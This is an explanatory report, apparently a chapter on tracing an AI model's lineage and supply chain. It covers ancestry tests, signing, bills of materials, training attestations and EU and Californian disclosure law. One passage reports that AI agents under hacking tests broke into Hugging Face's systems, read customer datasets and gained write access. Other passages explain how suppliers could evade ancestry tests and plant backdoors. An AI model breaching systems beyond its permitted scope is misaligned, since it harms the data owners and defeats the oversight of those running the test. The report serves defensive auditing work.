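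To run the test, the developer of the possible ancestor takes a random sample of training passages x1 to xn and looks up the position ti at which its model read each one. It then obtains the probability that the suspect assigns to each passage and computes the Spearman correlation between ti and

log p_suspect(xi) − log p_reference(xi).

The reference is an unrelated model. Subtracting its score corrects for the fact that some passages are easy for any model to predict.

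Developers normally shuffle their data before training. Even if an unrelated model was trained on the same passages, its training did not depend on this shuffle, so any correlation with the shuffled order must be due to chance. The p-value therefore has the same kind of guarantee as the one from the permutation test on weights.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. It converts a correlation to a p-value the same way the matching test on weights does. A correlation of 0.01 over 100,000 passages gives a t-statistic of about 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.0008. Over a million passages, the same correlation gives a t-statistic of about 10 and a p-value near 10⁻²³.

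On the Pythia models, the training-order test correctly distinguishes the fine-tune from the independent model, which the agreement test failed to do. The p-value against the Pile-trained model's training order is 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the fine-tune and 0.96 for the independent model.

Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on over 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and Ai2's OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Their abstract reports p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases, but the detailed results contain seven exceptions, four from Pythia and three from OLMo. The OLMo exceptions had p-values below 10⁻⁴.

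Three of the Pythia fine-tunes, all small, had p-values above 10⁻⁵. These models had also become much worse at predicting the original training data, with a loss of 4.5 to 5.6 per token, compared with about 3 for their base models. Kuditipudi and colleagues regard this decline as the tradeoff for escaping detection. It may matter little to a company that needs only a narrow assistant, which can do its job without predicting general web text well.

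Ordinary further training did not hide the order of the training data. One OLMo model was trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and testing for the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers also found an apparent labelling error in a widely used research model. pythia-2.8b-deduped is documented as trained on the deduplicated Pile, but its outputs match the training order of the ordinary Pile, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

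The test works best when the service returns token probabilities. If it returns only text, the tester can give the model the start of each passage and check whether it produces the actual next token. One attempt on each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for an OLMo model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a typical test would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. Millions of queries may still exceed a service's limits or attract its operator's attention.

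A developer can sometimes test text without access to the model that produced it. One method counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another method repeats the last part of the training run with the data in a new order and checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. Results for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model varied widely with 640 tokens, partly because there were only two retrained copies.

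The main obstacle is that the tester needs the training data in its original order. The hospital does not have this for θ0, and most developers of open models do not publish it. The hospital could ask θ0's developer to run the test on the assistant. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could publish part of the order, such as the sequence in which a model read Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result. Outsiders would also need evidence that the developer had not made up the order afterwards, because anyone with access to the suspect model could sort passages by how well it predicts them and present the result as an old training log.

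### Sets of possible ancestors

Both tests look for one ancestor, but the hospital's assistant has several. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns a set of models instead. With a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, the set should contain every true ancestor among the candidates. It should also contain as few unrelated models as possible.

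The procedure starts by assuming that all candidates are equally far from the suspect. It measures each candidate's distance from the suspect, for instance as the share of prompts on which their next tokens differ, and finds the closest candidate. To test whether chance could explain that closeness, it shuffles the scores among the candidates, separately for each prompt, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the real result is unusual compared with the shuffled ones, it adds that candidate to the set and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when the closest remaining candidate is no closer than chance would explain.

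Suppose the assistant agreed with firm 1's model on 62 per cent of prompts, with θ0 on 57 per cent and with every other candidate on 40 per cent. The procedure would pick out firm 1's model, then θ0, and then stop. It could not include firm 2's model, because nobody published it under its own name.

Qiu and colleagues collected 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters and known chains of fine-tuning. When a suspect model had two ancestors among 50 candidates, the set their test returned contained both in 96 per cent of cases and had 2.1 members on average. The test used 100,000 prompts by default, far more than Nikolić's, though suspects with one ancestor needed only about 15,000.

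The 95 per cent guarantee holds only as the number of prompts grows very large, and it accounts only for chance variation in the choice of prompts. If fine-tuning has made an ancestor no more similar to the suspect than unrelated models are, the procedure will stop before reaching it. The guarantee also does not limit how many unrelated models the set contains, since a set of all the candidates would satisfy it. Unrelated models are never exactly equally distant from the suspect, and with 100,000 prompts even a one-percentage-point difference is statistically significant. The sets in the experiments stayed small, but they grew with the number of candidates when the suspect had one ancestor or none.

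Qiu and colleagues also suggest using the p-value from the first round as a "non-infringement score". A high score would support a company's claim that it did not copy any of the candidates. The score averaged above 0.85 for unrelated models and close to zero for derivatives. But a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. A company could get one by using too few prompts or by leaving the real parent off the list of candidates.

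### Shared wrong answers

Scholars trace the descent of manuscripts by looking for copying errors that several manuscripts share, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It uses multiple-choice questions, so two models can word their answers differently and still count as agreeing. It calls the set of questions that lead to one answer a decision region, and tests whether the suspect model has inherited these regions from the source model.

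Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, and keeps 40 that the source model gets wrong in a distinctive way. The source must usually choose the same wrong answer when the options appear in a different order. It must also prefer that answer by a good margin, so that a little fine-tuning is unlikely to change it. An unrelated model must rarely choose it. The suspect model then answers each of the 40 questions with the options in four different orders, and its score is the share of these 160 answers that match the source's choice.

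In one example, the source was Qwen2.5-7B. On 40 random questions, its official instruction-tuned version made the same choice as the source on 32, and an unrelated Qwen3 model did so on 21. On the 40 selected questions, the instruction-tuned version matched the source on 39 and the Qwen3 model on 10. The Qwen3 model therefore matched the source only as often as random guessing among four options would, even though Alibaba made both models.

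Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They report an AUC of 0.967, which means that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair 96.7 per cent of the time. With the threshold set to allow at most 1 per cent false positives, Stemma recognised 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8 per cent). They chose this threshold using the same 770 pairs, so a tester who had to set a threshold beforehand might do slightly worse. At these rates, a search in which only 2 per cent of models were derivatives would again have a precision of about 64 per cent.

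Like the tests on weights, Stemma cannot distinguish a parent model from a sibling, and Zhang and colleagues count any two models from the same family tree as related.

### Merging, distillation, new prompts and evasion

None of these studies gives a separate accuracy figure for merged models. Kuditipudi and colleagues include models made by averaging several fine-tunes. Qiu and colleagues cite merging as a reason a model may have several ancestors, but the ancestors in their tests come from chains of fine-tuning. Stemma's benchmark has one merged model in each of seven families. These models account for 14 of the 98 related pairs. Stemma missed 12 pairs in all, so it could have missed none of the merged pairs or as many as 12 of them.

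The 12 related pairs that involve distilled models have the same problem. These models also started from the weights of the source's family and were then trained on another model's answers. A high Stemma score therefore means that the original family's behaviour survived distillation. It does not show whether Stemma can recognise the teacher, which a company would want to know if it suspected a rival of training on its model's outputs.

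The evidence on changed prompts is much better. A hosted assistant usually adds a system prompt and a chat format to the user's message, and the tester cannot remove them. Zhang and colleagues tested official chat models with new system prompts, personas such as Stephen Hawking, instructions to reason step by step, retrieved documents and different levels of randomness. Over 1,260 pairs, Stemma had an AUC of 0.995 and recognised 93.5 per cent of related pairs at a 1 per cent false positive rate. The suspects here had no further fine-tuning, which may explain why the results were better than in the main test. The hospital's assistant would have both a new system prompt and training by two more firms.

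Next-token agreement did much worse when prompt formats differed. In the main test, where some models received plain text and others a chat format, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.556 for Nikolić's score, barely better than chance. When every model received plain text, the AUC rose to 0.988, above Stemma's 0.965, although Stemma still recognised more related pairs at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. The comparison is a little unfair to Nikolić and colleagues because it used the raw agreement rate without their control models. A chat format probably lowers a suspect's agreement with both the parent and the controls, so the full test might have done better.

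The evaluations by Nikolić and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues do not cover deliberate evasion. Crude evasion might not work well. Suppose a supplier replaced half of the suspect model's first tokens with others that matched no other model. In the earlier example, agreement would fall from 620 to 310 for the parent and from 540 to 270 for the closest control, and z would drop from 3.6 to about 2.0. The replacements would damage the supplier's own product, and the tester could raise z to about 3.9 by using four times as many prompts.

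A supplier that could recognise the test prompts could evade detection more easily, by changing only its answers to those prompts. Stemma is vulnerable to this because it uses a well-known public set of questions, and Zhang and colleagues recommend private or mixed sets instead. However, if the questions are private, nobody else can check an accusation until the tester reveals them. Training-order tests are harder to anticipate because the passages can come from anywhere in a huge corpus. Evasion can make any of these tests fail to detect a related model, but it does not weaken the training-order test's guarantee against false accusations.

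### Whether an API serves the model it names

Customers of a hosted service may simply want to know whether the model behind an API (the interface through which software sends it prompts) is the one they are paying for. A host could save money by substituting a smaller model or a more heavily quantised copy. Ancestry tests are unsuited to detecting a quantised copy. Stemma's benchmark, for example, counts quantised copies as related to the original, so a host that had secretly switched to one would probably pass.

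An audit for substitution has to test whether two models are the same, not just related. Zhang and colleagues mention two methods from 2026. One is a rank-based test by Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the permutation test on weights. The other, published in May by Fang, Feng and colleagues, measures how stable a model's answers are near the limits of its knowledge. This is sensible because most models answer easy questions alike but differ in which questions they answer unreliably.

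The logic of a rank test is easy to set out. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and generates, say, 99 answers to a prompt. It then gets one answer from the API, scores all 100 in the same way and notes where the API's answer ranks. If both are the same model with the same settings, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely. Suppose that over 200 prompts the API's answer ranks in the top half 130 times, when the auditor would expect about 100. Then

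z = (130 − 100)/√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2,

and the API is almost certainly not serving the same model with the same settings.

A shift in the ranks might still have an innocent cause, such as a different system prompt or level of randomness, so the auditor has to match the host's settings or ask for them. The hospital knows that its host rounds the assistant's weights to 4 bits, so it would need the rounded file as its reference. If it used firm 3's original weights instead, a sensitive audit could flag a change that the host had declared.

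Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the host in the example sent only one request in five to the other model, the expected number of top-half ranks would fall from 130 to 106, and z to about 0.8. The auditor would need 25 times as many prompts, or 5,000, to get back to 4.2. A host that recognised the audit could also send the auditor's prompts to the genuine model and everyone else's to the cheaper one. An audit is harder to recognise if its prompts are mixed into ordinary traffic over several weeks than if they are all sent in one afternoon.

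All this requires a trusted copy of the model. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of an open model. If the model is closed, an outsider can at best compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, and has no independent copy to check the developer's service against.

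## Signatures, bills of materials and proofs of training

An auditor who compares a hosted model with a trusted copy first has to know that the copy is genuine. A digital signature can confirm this by showing who released the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show how the developer made the file. That information has to come from a bill of materials, in which a supplier lists the models, datasets and code that went into a product, or from an attestation of the training run, which secure hardware or a mathematical proof can back up. The developer ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the same format can hold all of these records. This makes them easy to combine but also easy to confuse.

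### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, called a hash. Changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies one exact file, so it can't serve as an ancestry test, which has to recognise a model after fine-tuning.

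The developer signs the file's hash with a private key to show who published the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the private key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature format that followed in June.

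The developer first runs the tool on the model's whole folder, including the weights, configuration and tokeniser. The tool hashes every file and writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of file paths with their hashes:

M = {(path1, H(file1)), …, (pathm, H(filem))}.

The tool then signs the manifest once and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model's files unchanged. The recipient's copy of the tool checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares them with the manifest. If any file differs, the check fails.

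Signing the manifest as a whole prevents anyone from passing off files from different releases as a single release. If a developer signed each file separately, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's tokeniser, and every signature would still be valid.

The recipient also needs to know whose key to expect. The format accepts certificates from a company's own system, self-signed certificates, bare keys and Sigstore, a service that removes the need to manage a long-term key. With Sigstore, the developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a short-lived certificate tied to that login. The recipient must then enter both the identity and the provider it expects, as the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. A self-signed certificate is much weaker evidence of identity, since anyone can make one in firm 1's name.

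Firm 2 had changed the weights, so if firm 1 had signed θ1, firm 3 could have detected that its download was not firm 1's release. But firm 2 could have deleted the signature file, and firm 3 would have noticed only if it expected one. A signature also does not cover the weights after any change, even a legitimate one. The host rounded θ3 to produce the hospital's θ4, so firm 3's signature on θ3 cannot verify θ4, and the host has to sign θ4 itself.

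Little public evidence exists on how widely developers sign their models. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps to lead the project, reports that Nvidia's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard. This does not establish how many models on those hubs are signed, or how many users check the signatures. Maruseac and colleagues called the format ready for adoption in June 2025, but the software package still had an "alpha" label in October, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

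### Imitated and reused account names

A valid signature can still belong to the wrong supplier. In 2026 someone uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter to Hugging Face. For 18 hours, anyone who loaded it also ran malware that stole browser sessions, passwords for file servers and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. Researchers linked the fake to six other uploads from a single account, several of them named after popular models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

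The impostor could have signed these files, and the signatures would have passed a check against the impostor's own identity. A signature protects users only if they already know which identity OpenAI signs with, ideally from OpenAI's website rather than the page they are trying to verify.

An account name can also pass to a new owner. Suppose firm 1 closes its account and the hub lets a new user register the same name. An existing script that downloads firm 1's model by name would then fetch whatever the new owner uploaded. If the script contained the expected hash, it could reject the new file.

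### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Users who have the right account name still depend on the hub to deliver the files the developer uploaded. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that run on the platform). It made a stronger claim about the company's own container images and published packages, describing them as "verified clean".

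Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline of the attack. The company found that the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets, and that the attack affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

Dubach explains the limits of these findings in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents reached a small set of source-code repositories and obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had shipped through its software supply chain, but that does not mean the agents could not have made one.

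The reports therefore give no reason to think that anyone altered a hosted model, but they rest on Hugging Face's own investigation, which users cannot repeat. If a developer had signed a model before uploading it, with a key that Hugging Face did not hold, any user could check whether the files had changed since. A hash displayed only on the hub would be less useful, since an intruder who could replace the model might also be able to replace the hash.

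### What goes into a bill of materials

Software companies use bills of materials to find which products contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. Two standard formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. SPDX groups its fields for them into an AI profile and a dataset profile.

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Component of type "machine-learning-model" | AIPackage |
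| Its parent | Ancestors, under "pedigree" | A "descendantOf" relationship |
| How it was trained | modelParameters, in the model card | informationAboutTraining, hyperparameter |
| A training dataset | Component of type "data" | DatasetPackage, with a "trainedOn" relationship |
| How the data was made | Linked documentation | dataCollectionProcess, dataPreprocessing |
| File hash | hashes | verifiedUsing |
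| Supplier | supplier | suppliedBy |

*Minimum Elements*, a proposal for software that scores bills of materials, uses the same CycloneDX fields for models, training techniques and datasets. Such software can check that a supplier has filled in a field, but not that the entry is true. The fields can also be vague. CycloneDX lists broad training approaches, such as "supervised" and "reinforcement-learning", and all three firms in the hospital's chain could truthfully have entered "supervised".

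Governments published guidance on these records in 2026. In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials, covering models, datasets, infrastructure and security, among other things. In July the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, updated the guidance for software in general in its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). ASD's ACSC (2026), an Australian co-publisher of the update, notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

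The G7 list would have helped the hospital. It includes a hash of the model file and the names of the model's producers, which can be any companies involved in pre-training, post-training or fine-tuning. The model's description should cover its lineage, including the predecessor used for fine-tuning and any models used for distillation, so it would have a place for firm 3's commercial teacher model. But the predecessor named there could be the wrong one, as firm 3's was. The hospital would also want the predecessor's hash, which a supplier can provide by listing that model as a separate component.

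The list separates the bill's author from the model's producer. If the hospital's host wrote and signed a bill for the whole chain, the signature would show that the host had made these claims, not that firm 1 or firm 3 had confirmed them. The G7 group also asks authors to mark a missing version number as unknown. It would be useful to do the same for missing parents, because a reader would ask about a parent marked "unknown" but might not ask about an empty field.

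The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes growing interest in AI bills of materials among security specialists, standards bodies, governments and industry. This interest does not indicate how many suppliers produce them. Most models on Hugging Face have no tags for their parent model or training data, so a bill generated automatically from the site's tags would usually omit both.

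### Linking a training run to its inputs

In a bill of materials, the supplier describes its own work. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A supplier can sign the bill, as the G7 group recommends, but the signature only protects the supplier's description from alteration. Sharif proposes an unbroken chain of attestations from the training data to the model's answers. The draft is one person's proposal, not a standard. Sharif states that no production system yet signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

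The simplest improvement is to have someone other than firm 3 sign the training record. If firm 3 rented a training service, that service could sign a record of which files it loaded and which program it ran. Firm 3 could not then alter the record without the service's help, although the hospital would have to trust the service.

Secure hardware moves some of this trust to a chip maker. A trusted execution environment isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including the computer's owner. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer built in. For firm 3's stage, the program would hash the starting weights, the dataset and the finished weights, and the report would link those hashes to the program. The hospital would have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to physical attack, and somebody would have to read the program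 to confirm that it does what firm 3 claims. The chip trains the model in the ordinary way, so most of the overhead comes from encrypting data as it moves in and out.

A zero-knowledge proof does not require a trusted chip. Firm 3 would publish the hashes of its starting weights, its data and its finished weights, then prove that some dataset D3 with the published hash satisfies

θ3 = A3(θ2, D3).

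The proof would convince the hospital that the equation holds without revealing the medical text in D3. Any random choices made during training would have to be fixed in advance and included in the statement.

Checking the proof has to be much cheaper than repeating the training. A method due to the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how this is possible for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work. Suppose firm 3 claims that C = AB for three square matrices with n rows. The hospital picks a random vector r and checks whether

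A(Br) = Cr.

If the numbers come from a finite set of q elements with suitable arithmetic, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/q. For n = 4,096, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. The hospital would still see all three matrices, but zero-knowledge systems apply similar random checks to values that the prover has fixed in advance and keeps hidden.

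The prover does far more work than the verifier. It must commit to the intermediate results of the whole run and express the calculation in exact arithmetic, whereas ordinary training constantly rounds its numbers. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 20 minutes. If proving the run took 10,000 times as long as the run, the same chip would need about 139 days.

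That factor is an assumption, and overheads differ greatly between proof systems. Under the same assumption, a proof for pre-training the model on 15 trillion tokens would occupy one chip for about 570,000 years. Proofs are therefore likely to become practical for short fine-tuning stages or single adapters well before they are practical for θ0. Secure hardware is more realistic for large runs.

An attested run can still produce a backdoored model. If D2 contained poisoned examples, a proof would show only that firm 2 had trained on exactly that dataset.

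### A record for the hospital's assistant

A complete record would have one entry for each stage, signed by whoever carried it out. In the table, h0 to h4 are the hashes of the signed manifests for θ0 to θ4, and the code versions are invented.

| Stage | Parent | Data | Method | Code | Responsible party and signer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Hash of the file list for D0 | Pre-training from random weights | pretrain 2.1 | Developer of the base | h0 |
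| 1 | h0 | Hash of D1; source of the answers | Instruction tuning | tune 0.9 | Firm 1 | h1 |
| 2 | h1 | Hash of D2; source of the Dutch answers | Supervised fine-tuning | tune 1.0 | Firm 2 | h2 |
| 3 | h2 | Hash of D3; version and prompts of the model that wrote the letters | Supervised fine-tuning | medtune 3.4 | Firm 3 | h3 |
| 4 | h3 | Hash of any sample text used for rounding | 4-bit quantisation | quant 1.7 | Hosting company | h4 |

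The hospital would first check every signature and confirm that its own files hash to h4. It would then work backwards, checking that each entry's parent is the result of the entry before it. A merged model would need an entry with several parents, each with its own chain.

In the hospital's actual chain, nobody wrote the entry for stage 2. If firm 3's software had hashed the weights as it loaded them, entry 3 would have h2 as its parent, but no entry would have h2 as its result. The hospital would know that somebody had changed firm 1's model before firm 3 downloaded it, but not who had changed it or how many undisclosed stages had produced h2.

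If firm 3 had copied h1 from firm 1's published record without hashing the file it was using, the chain would show no gap and every signature would be valid, but firm 3 would have signed a false statement in good faith. The training software should therefore supply the parent hash, rather than a person entering it by hand.

### Checking a signed statement

Suppliers can also sign statements that they know to be false. A signature makes such a statement harder to disown, but no more credible. If Rakuten had signed a bill of materials for Rakuten AI 3.0 that listed no parent model, customers could have compared its weights with those of DeepSeek V3 and held the company accountable for what they found. An anonymous uploader has less to fear, because they can abandon the account. A signature deters lying more when the signer has more to lose and when others can test the claim.

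| Field | Question it answers | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Parent hash | Which exact file did this stage start from? | Obtain the file and hash it; test the weights for shared ancestry |
| Data identifiers | What did the model train on at this stage? | Hash a supplied copy; repeat the training; test for the order of the data, if the developer recorded it |
| Method | How did the supplier change the weights? | Measure the rank of the change for an adapter; repeat a quantisation |
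| Code version | Which program made the change? | Run it again, or ask for a hardware attestation |
| Responsible party | Who can answer questions about this stage? | Confirm the signing identity outside the hub |
| Signature | Has anyone altered the entry since? | Verify it with the party's public key |

The quantisation entry should be the easiest to check. Natanzi and Tang's list of defences for model supply chains includes reproducible builds, where anyone who runs the same code on the same inputs gets an identical file. If the host's rounding program involves no randomness, the hospital could run it on θ3 and compare the result with h4. Fine-tuning is partly random, so the hospital could only look for a close match when checking firm 3's stage.

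The data entry is the hardest to verify. A hash of D3 can confirm that firm 3 handed over the file it had described, but not that it trained on that file and nothing else. If firm 3 had left a few hundred poisoned examples out of the file, repeating the run might not produce weights different enough from θ3 to reveal them. A hardware attestation or a proof could rule out extra data in that run. Firm 3 could still have added the examples in an earlier, unrecorded run, but then the hash of the recorded run's starting weights would match no previous entry.

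Cisco has published a standard for deciding whether one model derives from another, to accompany its Model Provenance Kit. Acceptable evidence is official documentation that names the parent and the method, technical checks such as matching hashes or comparing layers, or authoritative third-party analysis. Similar architectures or names are not sufficient. However, official documentation is a supplier's own statement, so a false model card could meet the standard even when the claimed relationship does not exist.

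Cisco's standard treats two models as independent when the evidence is ambiguous. Cisco argues that a false match can lead directly to a licensing accusation or a security alert, while other reviews will catch a missed match. That makes sense for legal accusations, but a missed match is the greater risk for the hospital. If researchers found a backdoor in a model that might be an ancestor of the hospital's assistant, the hospital would do better to treat the two as related until it had tested the assistant for the trigger.

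## What the law requires suppliers to disclose

The hospital can ask its suppliers for a record of every training stage, but they can refuse unless a contract or law requires them to provide it. The European Union and California now require some developers to document their models' training. How much this helps the hospital depends on which firms in its supply chain the rules cover and who can read the documents.

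### The EU's duties on model providers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train, unless it can do only a narrow range of tasks. Its provider is whoever develops it or has it developed, and supplies it commercially in the EU under their own name, even free of charge. When a developer uploads a model to a hub, the provider is the developer, not the hub.

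The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the provision as amended to 27 July 2026, contains four main duties.

| Duty | Content | Recipient | Does it apply to exempt open-source models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Training and testing process, evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Information for downstream developers | Capabilities and limitations | Firms that build the model into an AI system | No |
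| Copyright policy | How the provider complies with EU copyright law, including opt-outs by rights holders | No named recipient | Yes |
| Training summary | A "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content | The public | Yes |

Because the hospital only uses the assistant, the training summary is the only disclosure it can count on seeing. Article 53 does not mention a base model. The annexes it refers to and the AI Office's template for the summary determine how much a provider must disclose about the earlier models its model was built from.

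The open-source exemption covers models whose developers publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. It excludes models with systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open releases are transparent, but acknowledges that they may reveal little about the training data, so open models still need a summary of that data. The justification is weak for training history, because published weights don't show which training stages produced them, and the exemption removes the duty to document those stages.

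A licence does not qualify for the exemption if it limits use to research, requires extra permission above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to language models to make a separate agreement, so it probably does not qualify. Charging for the model also rules out the exemption, though a developer can sell optional support.

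The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, request corrective measures, including a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a firm that fine-tunes an older base model in late 2026 may find no summary of its training data. If these providers no longer have some of the information about their training data, they can disclose and justify the gap.

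### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. According to the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines give an indicative test based on compute. If training the original model took C operations and the modification took M, the modifier becomes a provider when

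M > C/3.

The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The threshold still appeared to apply on 25 October 2026, when the Commission's page for Article 53 linked to the 2025 guidelines.

A fine-tuner above the threshold has to document only its own modification, including any new sources of training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold and therefore creates no provider duties.

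Pre-training a small model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which puts the threshold at 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷, which is 500,000 times less than the threshold. Short fine-tuning stages can still weaken a model's refusals or plant a backdoor, so compute is a poor measure of the changes that matter most to the hospital. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but prefers it because developers can estimate it easily. Since the test is only indicative, the Commission could in principle decide that a modification far below the threshold had changed a model significantly.

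If the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate how much compute it took to train the original model, the threshold for becoming a provider drops. It falls to a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and to a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A fine-tuner can therefore become a provider because the original developer kept its compute figures secret.

### Three firms and one threshold

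Suppose the hospital's base model, θ0, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and has no systemic risk. The threshold is then 10²⁴. Firms 1, 2 and 3 each use 0.4 × 10²⁴, so none of them becomes a provider under the compute test. A single firm that used their combined 1.2 × 10²⁴ in one modification would have become a provider.

The guidelines' rules for modifiers compare one modification with one original model. They do not cover successive modifications by different firms, or specify whether firm 2's "original" is θ0 or the model it received from firm 1. The table shows the threshold under each reading, in units of 10²⁴ operations.

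| Firm | Compute used | Threshold if θ0 is the original | Threshold if the firm's starting model is the original | Threshold if the firm cannot estimate the original's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.033 |

If each firm's starting model counts as the original, each firm's work raises the threshold for the next. Three firms that each stayed just below the threshold could then multiply the total compute by almost (4/3)³, or about 2.4, without any of them becoming a provider. If θ0 remains the original throughout, they could almost double the total. But if the firms could not estimate the compute used to train their starting models, each would exceed the fallback threshold by a factor of twelve.

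The Commission could close this gap by requiring firms to add up the compute of successive modifications, but firm 3 could not do this if the chain included a firm it had never heard of. Each firm would have to pass on a running total with the weights.

Some modifications may be far above the threshold. If the Kimi base accounted for a quarter of all the compute behind Cursor's Composer 2, the later training used three times the base model's compute, or nine times the one-third threshold. Cursor's legal position would still be unsettled, because the test is indicative and the European Commission assesses each case on its facts. In 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications met the criterion but expected the number to grow.

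The quantisation by the hospital's host uses almost no training compute, so it would not meet the criterion either. If θ0 qualifies for the open-source exemption and the three firms stay below the threshold, the Act's rules on general-purpose models do not require anyone in this chain to publish anything except a summary of D0. The medical text, the Dutch questions and the names of the firms that used them can remain undisclosed.

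### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 covers fine-tuners more directly. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use by Californians. AGORA's archive of AI legislation has the current text under *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to document their training data on their websites, and must do so again before releasing a substantial modification. The section sets no compute threshold, so even a short fine-tuning stage could count as a substantial modification if it changed the system enough. AI Law Wiki's *California AB 2013* listed the law as in force in June 2026.

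The documentation must include a twelve-item summary of the datasets. The items include the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size and type, when it was collected and first used, and any cleaning. The developer must also state whether it bought or licensed the datasets and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information.

The twelve items do not include the name of the base model. The law requires documentation of data "used by the developer", which firm 3 could take to mean only D3, although the required summary covers datasets used in "the development" of the system. Under the narrower reading, a reader would learn only about the last stage. The item on synthetic data would require firm 3 to disclose that it had used generated text, but not which commercial model wrote its practice discharge letters.

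The hospital might not benefit from the law even in California, because its assistant helps staff and so may not count as a system for public use. If firm 3 also offered its medical model to the public, the hospital could read the documentation for that release.

### American proposals and Chinese drafts

Federal policymakers in the United States have focused on a model's country of origin. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the debate in Washington had moved towards banning open-weight models from certain countries and requiring country-of-origin labels.

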